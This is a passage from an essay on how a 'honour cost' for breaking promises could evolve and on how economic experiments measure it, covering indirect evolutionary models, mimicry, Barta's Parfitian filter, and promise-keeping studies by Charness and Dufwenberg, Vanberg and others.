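The hitchhiker posts a bond because it gets her out of the desert. An honour cost needs a different explanation, since nobody in the story chooses to have one. Schwarz said that a designer could build agents with such preferences, but people have no designer. Several economists have instead tried to show that people with a conscience end up materially better off than people without one, which would explain how consciences could spread without anyone planning it.

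### Would a selfish person choose a conscience?

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether the purely self-interested person of economic theory would want a conscience. His example was blushing, which may give away a lie and embarrass the liar. But being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. The tastes that emerge from his model are useful because they bind people to acts that will later seem unattractive.

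Suppose the hitchhiker could choose her own h before setting out, and the driver could see it. The driver would leave her to die if h were zero and take her home if h were above 1,000, so even someone who cared only about money and survival would choose to care about honour too.

People usually can't choose their tastes this way, but the same comparison can still explain which tastes are common if people whose tastes bring them higher material payoffs have more children or imitators.

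### The indirect evolutionary approach

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this idea into a formal method in 1992, now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lists Frank among its forerunners, along with earlier work by Gary Becker and others. The method has three steps:

1. Each player has fixed preferences and chooses rationally given them.
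2. The players' choices determine their material payoffs.
3. Types of player with higher average material payoffs become more common.

Utility matters only in the first step. A guilty conscience affects whether it spreads only by changing what someone does, so the modeller can't make honour successful by adding a bonus for feeling honourable.

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, say that people may inherit preferences genetically or pick them up from parents and peers. They want to explain the preferences people bring to an experiment, not what people learn during it. Players in their model inherit a preference and work out for themselves what to do, whereas players in standard evolutionary game theory inherit a strategy, usually a simple one such as "always defect".

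This approach supports an honour cost if people who bear it do at least as well in material payoffs as people who don't.

### Honourable and plain players

Suppose that players meet at random to play the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A share x of them are honourable, and the rest are plain players, who always defect. Honourable players cooperate unless they recognise that their partner is plain. They recognise a plain partner with probability q, and they never mistake each other for plain players.

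An honourable player gets 3 from an honourable partner. From a plain partner she gets 1 if she recognises him and 0 if she doesn't. A plain player gets 5 from an honourable partner who fails to recognise him and 1 from everyone else. The average payoffs are:

- honourable player = 3x + q(1 − x)
- plain player = 1 + 4x(1 − q)

The honourable player does at least as well if x(3q − 1) is at least 1 − q.

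| Probability q of recognising a plain player | Smallest share of honourable players at which honour pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any share |
| 0.9 | About 6 per cent |
| 0.8 | About 14 per cent |
| 0.6 | 50 per cent |
| 0.5 | 100 per cent |
| Below 0.5 | None |

Gauthier's comparison of constrained and straightforward maximisers gives the same condition if constrained maximisers always recognise each other.

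At q = 0.8, honour spreads through the whole population if more than about 14 per cent of agents have it, and dies out if fewer do. The example can therefore explain why honour lasts where it is already common, but not how it began.

It also favours one of the two kinds of honour cost over the other. A player who loses honour by any defection, and minds enough to cooperate even with partners she knows to be plain, earns only 3x. A plain player in the same population earns 1 + 4x, which is always more. A player who loses honour only by cheating a cooperator can defect against plain players she recognises, so her type can survive.

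The example also shows that a sense of honour can be too strong as well as too weak. With the conditional cost, a player cooperates if she thinks her partner will do so with a probability above 1/(h − 1). Suppose q is 0.8 and one player in seven is honourable, which is the break-even share. A partner who shows no sign of being plain is then honourable with probability 5/11, so she cooperates with him if h is above 3.2. Someone with h = 11 would start cooperating with such partners when only about 2 per cent of people were honourable, and plain players would do better than her until the share reached one in seven. Someone with h = 3.2 would defect over that range, like everybody else, and lose nothing by it. Once nearly everyone is honourable, any h above 2 leads to the same behaviour.

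### When players can't see each other's preferences

If q is zero, an honourable player earns 3x and a plain player earns 1 + 4x, so the honourable player always earns less. Güth and Yaari avoided this result by assuming that players know each other's preferences. Later authors asked what happens without that assumption.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, compared visible and hidden preferences in a very general model. When players can see each other's preferences and interact in subgroups, a population of people who care only about their own material payoffs may be unstable, because people who also care about how others fare can invade it. When preferences are hidden and society forms many subgroups, self-interested preferences are stable against small invasions in practically any standard environment, and in many environments they take over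 from any starting point.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion about hidden preferences in 2007, but they also found that observing preferences very rarely may be enough to upset an equilibrium. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) explains that an equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching strategies can become unstable if players have even a very small chance of receiving a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences.

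Mutual defection in the game above is an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose that in one meeting out of a hundred, both players learn each other's type for certain. Honourable players cooperate when they learn that the other player is also honourable, and otherwise defect. They then earn 1 + 0.02x on average, while plain players earn 1. The advantage is tiny, but honourable players have it however few of them there are, so honour can begin to spread.

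Pardo shows that the quality of the signal matters more than its frequency. If the signal is almost uninformative, every such equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive it. Suppose each honourable player has an open face with probability 0.6 and each plain player with probability 0.4, and only 1 per cent of the population is honourable. Then only about 1.5 per cent of people with open faces are honourable, and an honourable player who trusted them all would be cheated by more than 98 per cent of them.

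### Small groups and similar partners

Such preferences can also spread when players don't know each other's types. Huck and Oechssler studied this case using a simplified ultimatum game. A proposer divides 2 dollars, offering either 1 dollar or a very small amount, say 10 cents. Plain responders accept both offers. Vengeful responders get extra utility from rejecting the small one, in which case neither player gets any money. Everyone plays everyone else in the group twice, once in each role.

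In a group of 11 people who all make the small offer, a vengeful member gives up 10 cents in each of ten meetings, or 1 dollar in total. But because she doesn't play against herself, she faces one fewer vengeful responder than a plain member does, which earns her an extra 1.90 dollars as a proposer. She ends up 90 cents ahead of the plain members. In a group of 21, she would give up 2 dollars and end up 10 cents behind them. Vengeful members have the advantage as long as the group has fewer than 20 people.

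Once roughly a majority of responders would reject a small offer, proposers do better by making the fair one. Huck and Oechssler prove that if groups split before they reach the critical size, proposers will make the fair offer almost all the time in the long run, however large the whole population is. They point out that proposers share only because they justifiably fear rejection.

A vengeful member of the group of 11 earns 19 dollars, which is more than the 18.10 her plain companions each earn but less than the 20 earned by someone in a group without any vengeful members. If types compete mainly across groups, she is at a disadvantage. That fits Ok and Vega-Redondo's finding that self-interest is stable when there are many groups.

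The approach can also support a taste for revenge outside bargaining. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, showed that in his model mutants with an incentive to return harm reproduce more successfully, even though returning it can no longer prevent the damage. Donald's willingness to bring Stormy down with him is a preference of this kind, but it benefits him only if blackmailers seldom misjudge him.

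People can also gain from honour if they tend to meet others like themselves. Suppose nobody can recognise anyone's type and honourable players always cooperate. Each player meets someone of her own type with probability s and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare honourable player earns 3s, so honourable players can spread if s is above 1/3. A rare plain player in an honourable population earns 5 − 4s, so plain players can't invade if s is above 1/2. Between these values the two types coexist. At s = 0.4, a third of the population is honourable, and both types earn 1.80.

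Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would prevail when players' preferences are private but similar people tend to meet. The answer was a mixture of selfishness and morality, where morality means doing what would bring the best material payoff if everyone else did the same. If κ is the weight on morality, a player's utility is:

- (1 − κ) × her material payoff + κ × what she would get if the other player did as she does

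In the present game, this leads to the same choices as an honour cost of 2κ/(1 − κ) on every defection. When κ is 1/3, the honour cost is 1 and the Prisoner's Dilemma turns into Chicken. When κ is 1/2, the honour cost is 2 and cooperation becomes dominant. Likewise, honour can first spread when s is 1/3 and can take over when s is 1/2. A researcher who knows how often people meet their own kind therefore has some evidence about the size of h before seeing anyone play.

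Players' preferences may affect whom they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it accounts for this. If honourable players could recognise each other perfectly and refuse everyone else, they would earn 3 from each meeting, while plain players would meet only each other and earn 1 each time.

### The problem of mimics

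If an agent benefits from being honourable because others can see it, the agent would benefit even more from looking honourable and cheating. Huck and Oechssler rejected Güth and Yaari's assumption for this reason, since every responder would like proposers to think him vengeful. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?*, a later LessWrong post, makes the same point about emotional commitments: "Bluffing out-competes commitment."

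In the recognition example with q = 0.8, honourable players fail to recognise a plain partner one time in five. Suppose this is because one plain player in five inherited a perfect disguise. A disguised player gets 5 from every honourable partner, while other plain players get 1, so the disguise spreads among plain players. As it spreads, q falls, and once q is below 0.5, plain players do better than honourable ones even when almost everyone is honourable. The LessWrong commenter who proposed the honour cost assumed that people are bad liars, and therefore has to explain why good liars haven't taken over.

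Frank's example of the blush suggests a reply, because people can't easily blush or stop blushing at will. Faking honour doesn't pay if it is difficult or costly enough. In a population where almost everyone is honourable, a mimic who spends d dollars per meeting on his disguise earns 5 − d, so he does worse than an honest player if d is above 2. The LessWrong post questions a similar answer because poker players and con artists seem to bluff quite well. It suggests that reputation could help, since people avoid someone they have caught bluffing. Reputation is less help between strangers who will never meet again.

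Honour could also survive alongside some cheating. Suppose honourable players can spend 20 cents to learn a partner's type for certain. With a plain partner, an honourable player who checks gets 1 instead of 0, before paying for the check, so checking is worth the money if more than 20 per cent of players are plain. If fewer are, honourable players stop checking, and plain players earn more and multiply until checking is worthwhile again. The population then settles at around 80 per cent honourable. The honourable share has to start above 10 per cent, because below that checking costs more than honourable players gain from cooperating with each other.

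### Barta's filter

These models assume that people choose rationally given their preferences, and let only the preferences evolve. Silas Barta's 2010 post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggested that the decision rule had evolved instead. Barta imagined a perfect predictor called Omega, which rescues a traveller only if it foresees that she will afterwards pay it one cent. Everyone it rescues is therefore the sort of person who pays. He called such a situation a *Parfitian filter*, and argued that natural selection had put our ancestors through many of them. For example, parents who didn't make sacrifices to care for their children left fewer descendants.

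Barta compared two explanations of why the survivor pays. In one, her utility function gives weight to Omega's benefit as well as her own. In the other, she cares only about herself but can use only decision rules that get through the filter. He called them "observationally equivalent" and preferred the second because it doesn't require assuming that she values Omega's welfare for its own sake. He didn't count the limit on her decision rule as an extra assumption, since both explanations already rely on natural selection.

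Barta also applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggested that the payoffs in the prison story might be correct, and that what feels like loyalty might be an evolved way of choosing well in such situations. Yudkowsky's view was that concern for a confederate changes the payoffs.

The commenter who replied with the honour cost thought that natural selection had instead tuned people's honour, their body language and their ability to read other people's, so that the average person did well with other average people in realistic situations. They disliked using encounters with omniscient beings to explain human behaviour, and thought that experiments could measure the honour term in the usual way.

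Both explanations predict that the passenger will pay, so a single payment can't distinguish them, but more specific versions make different predictions. An honour cost puts a fixed limit on the fare someone will pay, whereas under FDT the limit rises with the driver's accuracy. The honour cost also applies only to promises, so it wouldn't apply to Barta's traveller, who never speaks to Omega. A researcher could therefore test which version fits better by varying the fare and whether the passenger has made a promise.

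But neither side had stated a version of its view that such a test could refute. The commenter could explain payments made without a promise by adding gratitude. Barta hadn't specified a decision rule, and when readers complained, he replied that many rules would work, including those of people who pay because they feel honour-bound, grateful or afraid of hell. If people who feel honour-bound pass the filter, then passing it is no evidence that the rule changed rather than the preferences.

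Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, because it is hard to say which theory is simpler until both sides write theirs out in full. Barta's explanation assumes one fewer value, but it also needs assumptions to describe a rule that makes a selfish person pay, such as the graph that FDT requires. The commenter's honour cost needs a number and a condition under which it applies.

Selection alone can't distinguish maximisers with a conditional honour cost from constrained maximisers. The honourable players in the recognition example could be either type, though the constrained maximisers would prefer 5 to 3 and still not take the 5. If both groups make the same choices, they get the same material payoffs and spread equally fast.

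*How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* supports Barta's position in a more specific setting. It speculates that when people are good at predicting one another, those who can't be caught bluffing do better, and that this favours a way of reasoning similar to FDT. People might then justify that reasoning with superstitions, such as gods who are always watching, because they see no causal link between their act and the prediction. The post still doesn't explain why selection would produce a new rule when a strong enough fear of the gods would have the same effect.

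### What an origin can justify

A modeller who can explain how an honour cost would have arisen has a reason to expect one before she has seen anyone pay a driver. She may also be able to predict its form. She should expect people who can recognise cheats to feel free to cheat them back, while people who can't recognise anyone but mostly meet others like themselves may keep their word to everybody. The same reasoning doesn't support a distaste for taking the second box in Newcomb's problem, unless someone can show that our ancestors often met predictors who rewarded that distaste.

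But origin stories can be ad hoc too. A modeller can make honour survive by assuming that q is 0.8, or die out by assuming that it is 0.4. To support the term independently, she has to find out how well people judge whether a stranger will cooperate.

Even a correct explanation of how the preference evolved doesn't show that acting on it is rational. Huck and Oechssler's model can explain why people take revenge over an unfair offer, but not whether they should. A preference that helped people in small groups may also do nothing for someone who tips at a foreign restaurant she will never visit again.

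If the hitchhiker already has an honour cost of 1,500, she should pay under causal decision theory, whether her honour came from her genes or her upbringing. If her honour cost is zero, learning that honourable people left more descendants doesn't change what she would gain or lose by paying now. Barta would answer that it is too strict to require every rational act to bring a future benefit. That is a claim about the correct decision rule, and someone can reject it while accepting everything he says about how our moral feelings evolved.

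## Measure the cost and test it on new cases

A modeller who can explain how honour could have spread still has to measure how much of it people have. An experimenter can do this by offering people money to cheat or break their word, and raising the amount until they accept.

### Finding where someone switches

Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 dollars each, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0. The experimenter varies only T, the payoff from cheating a cooperator. One player cooperates as long as T is 6 or less and defects when it is higher. At T = 6, she turns down a gain of 3 dollars from cheating a cooperator, but her honour cost h may not be 3, because she chose without knowing what her partner would do. The same switching point implies different values of h depending on her beliefs about her partner and on which kind of honour she has.

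| Probability she gives to the other cooperating | h if every defection costs her honour | h if only cheating a cooperator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The experimenter can remove this uncertainty by having the other player move first and showing her that he cooperated. Her h is then 3 on either account. People seem willing to cooperate in that position. *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) cites an experiment by Kiyonari and colleagues in which many participants preferred cooperating to defecting, especially when they knew their partner would cooperate.

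Those 3 dollars measure everything that stops her from cheating, including sympathy and a dislike of unequal results. To isolate the cost of breaking a promise, the experimenter has to run the same game with and without a promise. If she starts cheating at a gain of 3 dollars without a promise and 7 dollars with one, the promise accounts for 4 of the 7 dollars.

The experimenter also has to rule out ordinary self-interest. If a selfish player thinks cheating has a 30 per cent chance of losing her 10 dollars of future business, she won't cheat for less than 3 dollars. Experimenters therefore pair strangers who stay anonymous and never meet again, and often hold back all results until the end.

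### When the temptation grows

If people cared only about money, the payoffs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma wouldn't affect their choices, because defecting would always pay more. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this with eight versions of the game. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points. Defecting against a cooperator paid 600 or 800, mutual defection paid 200 or 400, and cooperating with a defector paid between 20 and 180. The participants were 162 students in Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each played all eight games without learning any results until the end.

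About two thirds of each group cooperated in some games and defected in others, as people with a moderate honour cost would. Among the students, 25 per cent always defected and 8 per cent always cooperated, compared with 17 and 13 per cent of the online workers. When the gain from cheating rose from 100 points to 300, average cooperation fell from about 41 to 33 per cent among the students and from about 54 to 44 per cent among the workers.

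In a second experiment, 1,609 online workers each played only one of the eight games. The temptation to cheat now made no significant difference, and about 55 per cent cooperated at both levels. Gächter and colleagues had suspected that people who see only the payoffs change might feel they ought to react. Estimating h by offering the same person one price after another has this problem too, since the offers may encourage her to treat her honesty as something with a price.

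The most consistent result was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. An honour cost can explain part of this. When the researchers raised the payoff from mutual defection from 200 to 400, they also doubled the gain from defecting against a defector. In one pair of games, that gain rose from 110 points to 220, and cooperation in the second experiment fell from 61 to 47 per cent. But in another game they raised the gain to 360 by lowering the cheated player's payoff, and 50 per cent cooperated. In general, lowering that payoff had no significant effect on cooperation.

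Team reasoning fits that pattern better, because team reasoners compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and don't need to consider what a cheated player gets. A modeller who attributed all the cooperation to honour would therefore overestimate h.

A 2018 analysis by Mengel had pointed the opposite way. It covered 73 games from many experiments and found that the risk of being cheated explained cooperation best. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data using only the 36 games in which cheating always paid and mutual cooperation gave the pair the largest total. In those games the effect of risk was small and no longer significant.

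### Promises and expectations

Nobody in those games had promised anything, so we can't use them to measure what the hitchhiker loses by breaking her word. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) used a game closer to her situation. Player A can choose Out, which gives both players 5 dollars, or In. If A chooses In, player B can take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B 10 dollars and gives A 12 dollars, or nothing if the die shows a 1. Rolling therefore costs B 4 dollars and gives A 10 dollars on average. If A ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether B rolled.

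In one version, B could first send A a handwritten message saying anything he liked. Without messages, 44 per cent of the Bs chose to roll and 56 per cent of the As chose In. With messages, 67 per cent of the Bs chose to roll and 74 per cent of the As chose In. When Out paid each player 7 dollars instead of 5, messages raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25 to 49 per cent. Letting A write to B did not make B more likely to roll.

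Across the two versions in which B could write, 79 per cent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. That comparison exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll had more reason to say so. The increase of 22 to 24 percentage points from allowing messages is better evidence.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this increase by guilt aversion: a promise raises A's expectations, so B would feel guiltier about disappointing her. If B thinks A sees a 20 per cent chance that he will roll, he rolls only if θ, his guilt per dollar of her disappointment, is at least 2, but a θ of 0.5 is enough if he thinks she sees an 80 per cent chance. To test this, they asked the Bs to guess what the As had guessed about them. In the version with messages from B and 5 dollars for Out, the Bs who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average,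 and those who didn't guessed 45 per cent.

They also argue against a fixed cost of lying, which would not explain why people with higher guesses were more likely to roll. A fixed cost would also make bluffing at poker unpleasant, whereas players who expect deception don't feel let down by it. Among Bs with the same guess, those who had been free to make a promise were no more likely to roll than those who could only receive messages.

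Vanberg saw that none of this separates the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. People who plan to roll may also assume that others expect them to. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), he separated the two by switching partners.

He ran the experiment with 192 students in Jena, who played eight rounds with a new partner each time. Two players exchanged short messages before either knew who would decide. The computer then picked one of them to choose between keeping 14 euros and rolling the die, with the same payoffs as before. In half the pairs, it also gave the decider a new partner. The decider knew about the switch and could read what the new partner had heard from someone else. The new partner did not know, and so expected as much as if the decider had made the promise.

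| Situation of a decider who had promised to roll | Share who rolled |
|---|---|
| Still with the same partner | 73% |
| With a new partner who had received a promise from someone else | 54% |
| With a new partner who had received no promise | 52% |

Deciders knew that a new partner who had received a promise expected more than one who hadn't, yet they were hardly any more likely to roll for that person. Making a promise themselves raised the share who rolled by 19 percentage points, but only when they were paired with the person they had promised. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word in itself. But switching partners changed both who had made the promise and who had raised the expectation, so a defender of the guilt explanation could reply that people feel guilty only about expectations they raised themselves.

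In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) took a more direct approach by telling each decider what their partner expected. The partners did not know that anyone would pass on their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. In the first of three experiments, 84 students in Stockholm divided 120 Swedish kronor with a stranger. In the second, one player could send money to another, who received five times as much and could return some. The third repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages. If people feel guilt over disappointing someone, deciders should be more generous when their partner expects more. The correlations between partners' expectations and deciders' generosity were −0.08, 0.09 and −0.07, none significantly different from zero.

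In the third experiment, the partners of deciders who rolled expected on average 42 per cent of deciders to roll, while the partners of those who didn't roll expected 46 per cent. Ellingsen and colleagues suspect that the earlier link between guesses and choices came from people assuming that others think as they do. The third experiment had only 44 pairs, so it could have missed a modest effect. Nobody made a promise in any of the three experiments, so they don't show whether a promise makes people care more about a partner's expectations.

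*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a replication of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment in which even the experimenters couldn't see each person's choice. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so a wish to impress the experimenter doesn't explain them. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2008), B could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had without messages. A fixed penalty for breaking any promise does not predict that. Charness and Dufwenberg read the results as mainly favouring guilt.

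The evidence therefore supports a narrower trigger for h than "breaking one's word". The clearest effect came when people had made a promise in their own words and then faced the person they had made it to. If the hitchhiker's driver handed her over halfway to a colleague who had heard about her promise and expected the fare, Vanberg's results suggest she would be less likely to pay him than to pay the first driver.

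It is also hard to tell from these experiments how large h is. Rolling costs the decider 4 euros. Among the people Vanberg studied who had promised and still had the same partner, 27 per cent took the 14 euros instead of rolling, so their honour cost must have been below 4 euros. About 54 per cent would probably have rolled without the promise. The remaining 19 per cent rolled because of the promise, but keeping it could have been worth only 50 cents to someone who was almost willing to roll without it. Estimating h would require repeating the experiment with 12, 20 and 50 euros in place of 14. Even then, a modeller would have to extrapolate far beyond these amounts to predict who pays a fare of 1,000.

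Many people also avoid lying when no partner is relying on them. In one common experiment, participants roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting a higher number. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 experiments of this general type, with more than 44,000 participants. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a report paid its number in dollars, honest people would average $3.50, people who always reported a six would get $6, and this result would correspond to an average of about $4.10. The paper concludes that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. A modeller who treats the whole effect as a private honour cost would therefore expect too much honesty from people whom nobody could suspect of lying.

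### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's parameters

An estimate of h is most useful when it predicts choices that the modeller didn't use to produce it. Economists have argued over whether Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion passed this test. In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked accused Fehr and Schmidt of choosing parameters to fit the data and then presenting the fit as successful prediction.

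The choice of β, which measures how much people dislike being ahead, shows why such a charge is hard to settle. In their 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt gave 40 per cent of people a β of 0.6. In the ultimatum game, a proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, because she would rather give away a dollar than be further ahead. With β below 0.5, she offers as little as she thinks the responder will accept. Her offers therefore show only whether her β is above or below 0.5.

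In a *public goods game*, players can contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Suppose there are four players, and each gets 40 cents for every dollar anyone puts in. If the others contribute everything, a player who holds back a dollar gains 60 cents and ends up a dollar ahead of each of them. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, she contributes only if her β is at least 0.6. Someone with a β of 0.55 would make the same ultimatum offers as someone with a β of 0.6 but would not contribute here. If a modeller picks 0.6 after seeing people contribute, the public goods results no longer test the theory.

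Fehr and Schmidt rejected the charge in *On Inequity Aversion: A Reply to Binmore and Shaked* (2010). They said they had used ultimatum results to set the distribution of parameters, then checked whether the same distribution was consistent with behaviour in other games. That is a reasonable way to test a theory, but it doesn't settle the exact value of β where ultimatum offers don't determine it.

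Eckel and Gintis defended them on different grounds. Binmore and Shaked had complained that "far-reaching claims about human behavior are extrapolated from very slender data". Eckel and Gintis replied that scepticism is appropriate before accepting a theory, but not before proposing one. When the accepted theory fails, they argued, theorists should offer bold alternatives for experimenters to test. They also denied that the data were slender, since researchers in many countries had found people rejecting low offers in ultimatum games, which anyone who cared only about money would accept.

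However, that evidence supports the general claim that people care about more than money, and it does not show that Fehr and Schmidt found the right formula or parameters. Some of it even counts against their formula. Eckel and Gintis cite experiments in which responders rejected low offers less often when they knew a computer had made them. A person who disliked only the inequality would respond the same way whether the offer came from a computer or a person.

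A stricter test is to measure each person's parameters in one game and use them to predict what the same person does in another. Suppose someone chooses between 10 dollars for herself with nothing for a stranger, and x dollars for each of them, and she prefers the equal split once x is above 5. Her β is then 0.5. That is above the 0.4 she needs to return cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so she should cooperate there if she sees that her partner already has.

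Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann ran a test of this kind in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011). The same people played an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a Prisoner's Dilemma with one player moving first, and a public goods game. Inequity aversion predicted the group's behaviour fairly well but individuals' behaviour much less well. That may be good enough for a government that wants to know how many people will pay a voluntary charge, but a driver deciding whether to trust a particular hitchhiker needs to predict what she will do, and her behaviour in another game might not predict that.

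### Does honour survive practice?

Binmore also objects that most of these estimates come from people who are new to the game. He wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that more than half of participants cooperate in their first Prisoner's Dilemma, but about 90 per cent defect after around ten games. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, lists the conditions Binmore thinks an experiment should meet before anyone uses it to reject the assumption of selfishness. The game should be simple, the pay should be adequate, and the players should have time to learn by trial and error.

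Cooperation can fall even when players' sense of honour hasn't changed. A player with a conditional honour cost of 3, for example, cooperates only if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to do the same. After meeting a few cheats, she stops expecting cooperation and defects, although her h is still 3. Many economists explain the decline in contributions in public goods games this way. Andreozzi describes experiments in which over half of participants were willing to contribute if the others did, while about 30 per cent never contributed. Supporters of this explanation also point out that people often start contributing again when the experimenter puts them in a new group, which would be odd if they had learned that contributing was a mistake.

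An experimenter can test whether only beliefs change by asking people in every round how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the others. When Andreozzi and his co-authors did this in 2020, most participants were conditional cooperators at first, but by the tenth round about 60 per cent counted as purely selfish. Their willingness to return cooperation had itself declined, which falling trust can't explain. In Vanberg's data too, one estimate is that the probability of rolling fell by about 2 percentage points per round, after allowing for what deciders thought their partners expected.

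Andreozzi also cites an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which many people matched the contributions of computers they played against, even though those contributions were random. People can't betray a computer, so some of what looks like honour may be confusion about the game. To measure h, an experimenter could have people play against both a person and a computer, and count only the additional cooperation they show towards the person.

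Eckel and Gintis, who disagree with Binmore and Shaked about how much experience matters, say that most of the evidence shows it has little effect in games such as the ultimatum game. They add that Binmore and Shaked relied on surveys from 1995 for their claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore's explanation for the ultimatum results is that a proposer who expects responders to reject low offers does best to make a fair one, so learning need not make fair offers disappear.

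A modeller should choose which players to study based on what she wants to predict. Someone rescued from a desert once in her life is a beginner, so data from first-time players are appropriate. Taxi passengers promise and pay fares every week, so data from experienced players would be better for predicting what they do.

### People who refuse to name a price

There is also an objection to measuring h at all. On this view, a person of principle doesn't weigh her promise against what she could gain by breaking it, so valuing it at 1,500 dollars misdescribes her. It also seems to miss why others trust her. If she reconsidered her promise whenever a better offer came along, her partners would always have to worry about the next offer, and she would have many chances to talk herself into an exception.

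Binmore would say that a model need not describe what people think. Andreozzi recounts Binmore's example of a shopkeeper who takes a boy's money and then hands him his sweets. If asked why, the shopkeeper would sincerely say that it is the right thing to do. A game theorist can still explain why the norm lasts: cheating would damage the shop's reputation. Similarly, h could summarise what the hitchhiker would do at various fares even if she never thinks about a number.

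That reply works only if there is a fare high enough to make her break her word. Eckel and Gintis expect that there usually is. They treat honesty as a good like any other, so they expect people to choose less of it as it becomes more expensive. They cite a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people told the truth less often when honesty cost them more. That experiment and the 27 per cent who broke their promise for 4 euros show that many people don't follow an unconditional rule. But average honesty could fall as its price rises even if some people would never lie.

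Other evidence suggests that a fixed h is wrong even for people who do respond to money. Eckel and Gintis report a study by Munier and Zaharia, who had people in France and Romania play ultimatum games for about 7 dollars and for 50 times that amount. In Romania, the smallest acceptable share fell only from 16–20 per cent to 11–15 per cent, but in dollars it rose from a little over 1 to about 40 or more, almost as fast as the stakes. If insisting on fairness had been worth the same sum to responders in both games, they would have accepted a 5-dollar offer in the larger one.

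A similar experiment on promises could test whether breaking a promise has a fixed cost, has a cost that grows with the harm, or is ruled out by a rule. The experimenter would have to vary the decider's gain and the partner's loss separately, because raising both together does not distinguish a rule from a cost that grows with the harm. For example, three people might each have made a promise. The first loses 25 dollars' worth of honour by breaking it, whatever the circumstances. The second loses 50 cents' worth for every dollar of harm to the partner. The third always keeps her promises.

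| | Gains 4 by breaking it, partner loses 10 | Gains 40, partner loses 100 | Gains 40, partner loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 25 | Keeps it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Cost of 0.50 per dollar of harm | Keeps it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Rule | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

No experiment can prove that someone's honesty has no price. If she refuses the largest offer, say 500 dollars, she may be following a rule, or her h may be 501. The experimenter could look for other evidence by hiding the amount behind a button and letting people decide whether to look. Someone who weighs her promise against the gain has a reason to press the button, while someone who follows a rule can keep her word without knowing the amount. This works best when the hidden amount could be very large, because a person with a high h also has no reason to look if she is sure the amount is small.

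Most people who say they always keep their promises would still break one to take an injured child to hospital, but they might refuse any sum of money to break one. An experimenter could ask whether they would break a promise for larger and larger sums, and then whether they would do so for other reasons, such as an emergency or a partner who had lied to them first. If someone refuses every sum but accepts some of the reasons, her behaviour fits a rule with exceptions better than a single cost h. To predict what she will do, a modeller would need to know which exceptions she recognises.
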